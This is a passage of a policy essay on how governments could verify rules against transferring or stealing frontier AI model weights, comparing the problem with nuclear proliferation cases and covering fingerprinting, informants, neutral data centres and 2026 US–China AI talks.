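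For the fingerprint check, inspectors would send a chip a random problem that it could solve in time only if the declared model were already in memory. The deadline might be about 50 milliseconds, while loading a different model takes at least several seconds. A data centre that both sides trusted would hold its own copy of the model and check the answers afterwards. Inspectors could challenge all of a country's declared chips at once, so that an operator could not use one compliant cluster to answer challenges sent to another.

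Simple versions of the fingerprint check are possible with existing chip features, but nobody has designed a problem that would meet all these conditions. Harack and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone could secure the ledger against tampering. They judge that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

Fingerprints have a more basic weakness. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different code, so a recipient that fine-tuned a stolen model slightly would have a model that matched nothing in the registry. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia that recommends digital signatures for confirming where a model came from. A signature can show that a file is exactly the one its developer published,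 whereas testing how a model behaves cannot establish what it is.

Inspectors could treat every unregistered model as suspicious and ask its owner to show how it was made. If the country's chips had never run a training job large enough to produce the model, the model or much of the work behind it probably came from somewhere else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on advanced AI research, including the similar idea of testing developers' models for unexplained gains in ability. IAEA experts reasoned similarly in 2003 when they concluded that Iran's centrifuges were too good for the history it had given. The argument is weaker for AI because a developer could claim, perhaps truthfully, to have found a more efficient training method.

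Even a perfect registry would cover only the chips that inspectors monitored. A recipient could run its copy of the model on an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, where inspectors would not be checking for fingerprints.

### Who would discover a transfer?

Spies, exiles and a seized cargo did more than routine inspections to expose the nuclear transfers, so a plan for AI verification should be judged partly by whether it includes substitutes for these sources.

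| What helped in the nuclear cases | Possible counterpart for weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from inside the supply network (Libya) | Spying on the supplier, thief or recipient | A transfer may involve only a few people and no dealers |
| An exile group that named a site (Iran) | An employee who reports that a model has arrived | The government chooses who knows |
| A seized shipment (Libya) | None for the weights, only for chips | Chips do not show which model they will run |
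| Satellite images (Syria) | Images of large data centres | Small clusters look ordinary |
| Uranium particles on equipment (Iran and Libya) | A match between the recipient's file and the developer's | Inspectors must first obtain the file |

Intelligence gathering carries over to AI most directly. Scher suggests intercepting communications, following payments for rented chips and questioning people close to known researchers. He notes that several American–Soviet and American–Russian arms treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring, and an AI agreement could include the same promise. But he expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous physical input. A government that had received a finished model would need fewer chips and data centres than one doing large-scale research.

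One kind of transfer is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had been copying the abilities of American models since at least late 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly used distillation and disguised where their requests came from. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was common practice.

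If the accusation is right, the transfer was easier to detect than a secret copy of the weights would be, because every request had to pass through the American companies' own services. It would also have avoided most of the remedies above, because the companies kept their weights, no file crossed a border for an export official to license, and a distilled model has new weights and therefore a new fingerprint. There are no neutral inspectors to examine the evidence, so outsiders have to choose between the two governments' accounts.

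Informants could reveal transfers that left fewer traces. Scher proposes paying them and offering asylum to them and their families. He cites an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Harack and colleagues consider having selected officials regularly travel to a neutral place where they could report violations safely. To protect other secrets, each official might give only a single yes or no, and the organisers would combine the answers before anyone saw them.

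Harack and colleagues doubt this would work against a government with much at stake. It could hide the violation from everyone in the scheme, select loyal people or threaten their relatives. They assume such schemes can help in fairly open settings, such as university research, but not in armed forces or secret state projects. A government would probably keep a stolen model in a secret project. Still, members of the Khan network told the IAEA about dealings that Libya had left out, so governments should at least make it safe and worthwhile for people to talk.

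A tip is much more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher suggests a similar power for AI, though he notes that no member has ever used the one in the convention. A search might also come too late, since officials can move or delete a file much faster than Syria could bury a reactor.

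The seized cargo is the hardest to find an equivalent for in AI. The parts on the BBC China were physical evidence, and Libya could not quickly replace them. Customs officers can seize smuggled chips, and the Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports evidence of chip smuggling into China, though its scale is unknown. Seizing chips would limit how widely a recipient could use a stolen model, but even seizing a drive containing the weights would not stop the transfer if the sender had kept a copy.

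### Inspecting without creating another leak

Any inspector, camera or testing program with access to the weights could also be used to steal them. Governments worried about industrial espionage when they negotiated nuclear safeguards, but a nuclear inspector who learned a trade secret would still not have a working enrichment plant, whereas an AI inspector who copied the weights would have the finished product.

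Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency–security tradeoff. Information that proves a country's compliance may also make that country less secure. They regard this as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. It is particularly awkward for an agreement on transfer, because a careless inspection could itself cause a prohibited transfer.

The main proposal is a neutral data centre, whose hardware and software both sides would check before it began work. Each government could send it confidential information, and the centre would run an agreed program and release only the result. Inspectors might learn that a model's fingerprint was on the approved list without seeing its weights or knowing what it was used for. The registry by itself needs only fingerprints, and nobody can reconstruct a model from those.

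But some checks need the model itself. The neutral centre would hold copies to check the answers to its random problems, and Rinberg and colleagues' trusted computer has to rerun the model to test for leaks. Both would be obvious targets for thieves, so they would need protection at least as strong as the developer's. Confidential computing could provide part of that protection, if its builders could convince both sides that it was secure.

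The checking software has to be trustworthy too. A developer would want proof that a supposed fingerprint test was not secretly copying its weights, while inspectors would want to hide some test questions so the developer could not prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest letting both sides review the code while keeping parts of the test content secret, but they list the problem among those that still need research. Scher proposes having an AI system review a developer's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would then have to check that the system was reading the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

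Governments could take some precautions now. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from weapons sites, so that a government could admit inspectors without showing them anything else. A government could also hand over an encrypted list of its sensitive sites and reveal parts of it later. It could not then change the list unnoticed, but it could have left sites out from the start.

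### What governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal AI talks in Switzerland in 2024. American officials wanted to discuss the risk of losing control of AI, but the Chinese delegation turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tended to see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

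In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

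Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced that the two countries would also create "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

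None of the commitments described so far covers stolen or transferred models. The guardrails might eventually cover them, but the September dispute over distillation suggests this would be among the hardest subjects to settle.

The incident channel could carry a warning about a theft if both governments wanted it to. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. His example of a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, rather than the theft of a model. The channel might be useful if criminals stole a model that threatened both countries. If one government suspected the other of the theft, it would probably investigate in secret first,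 as the CIA did with Khan.
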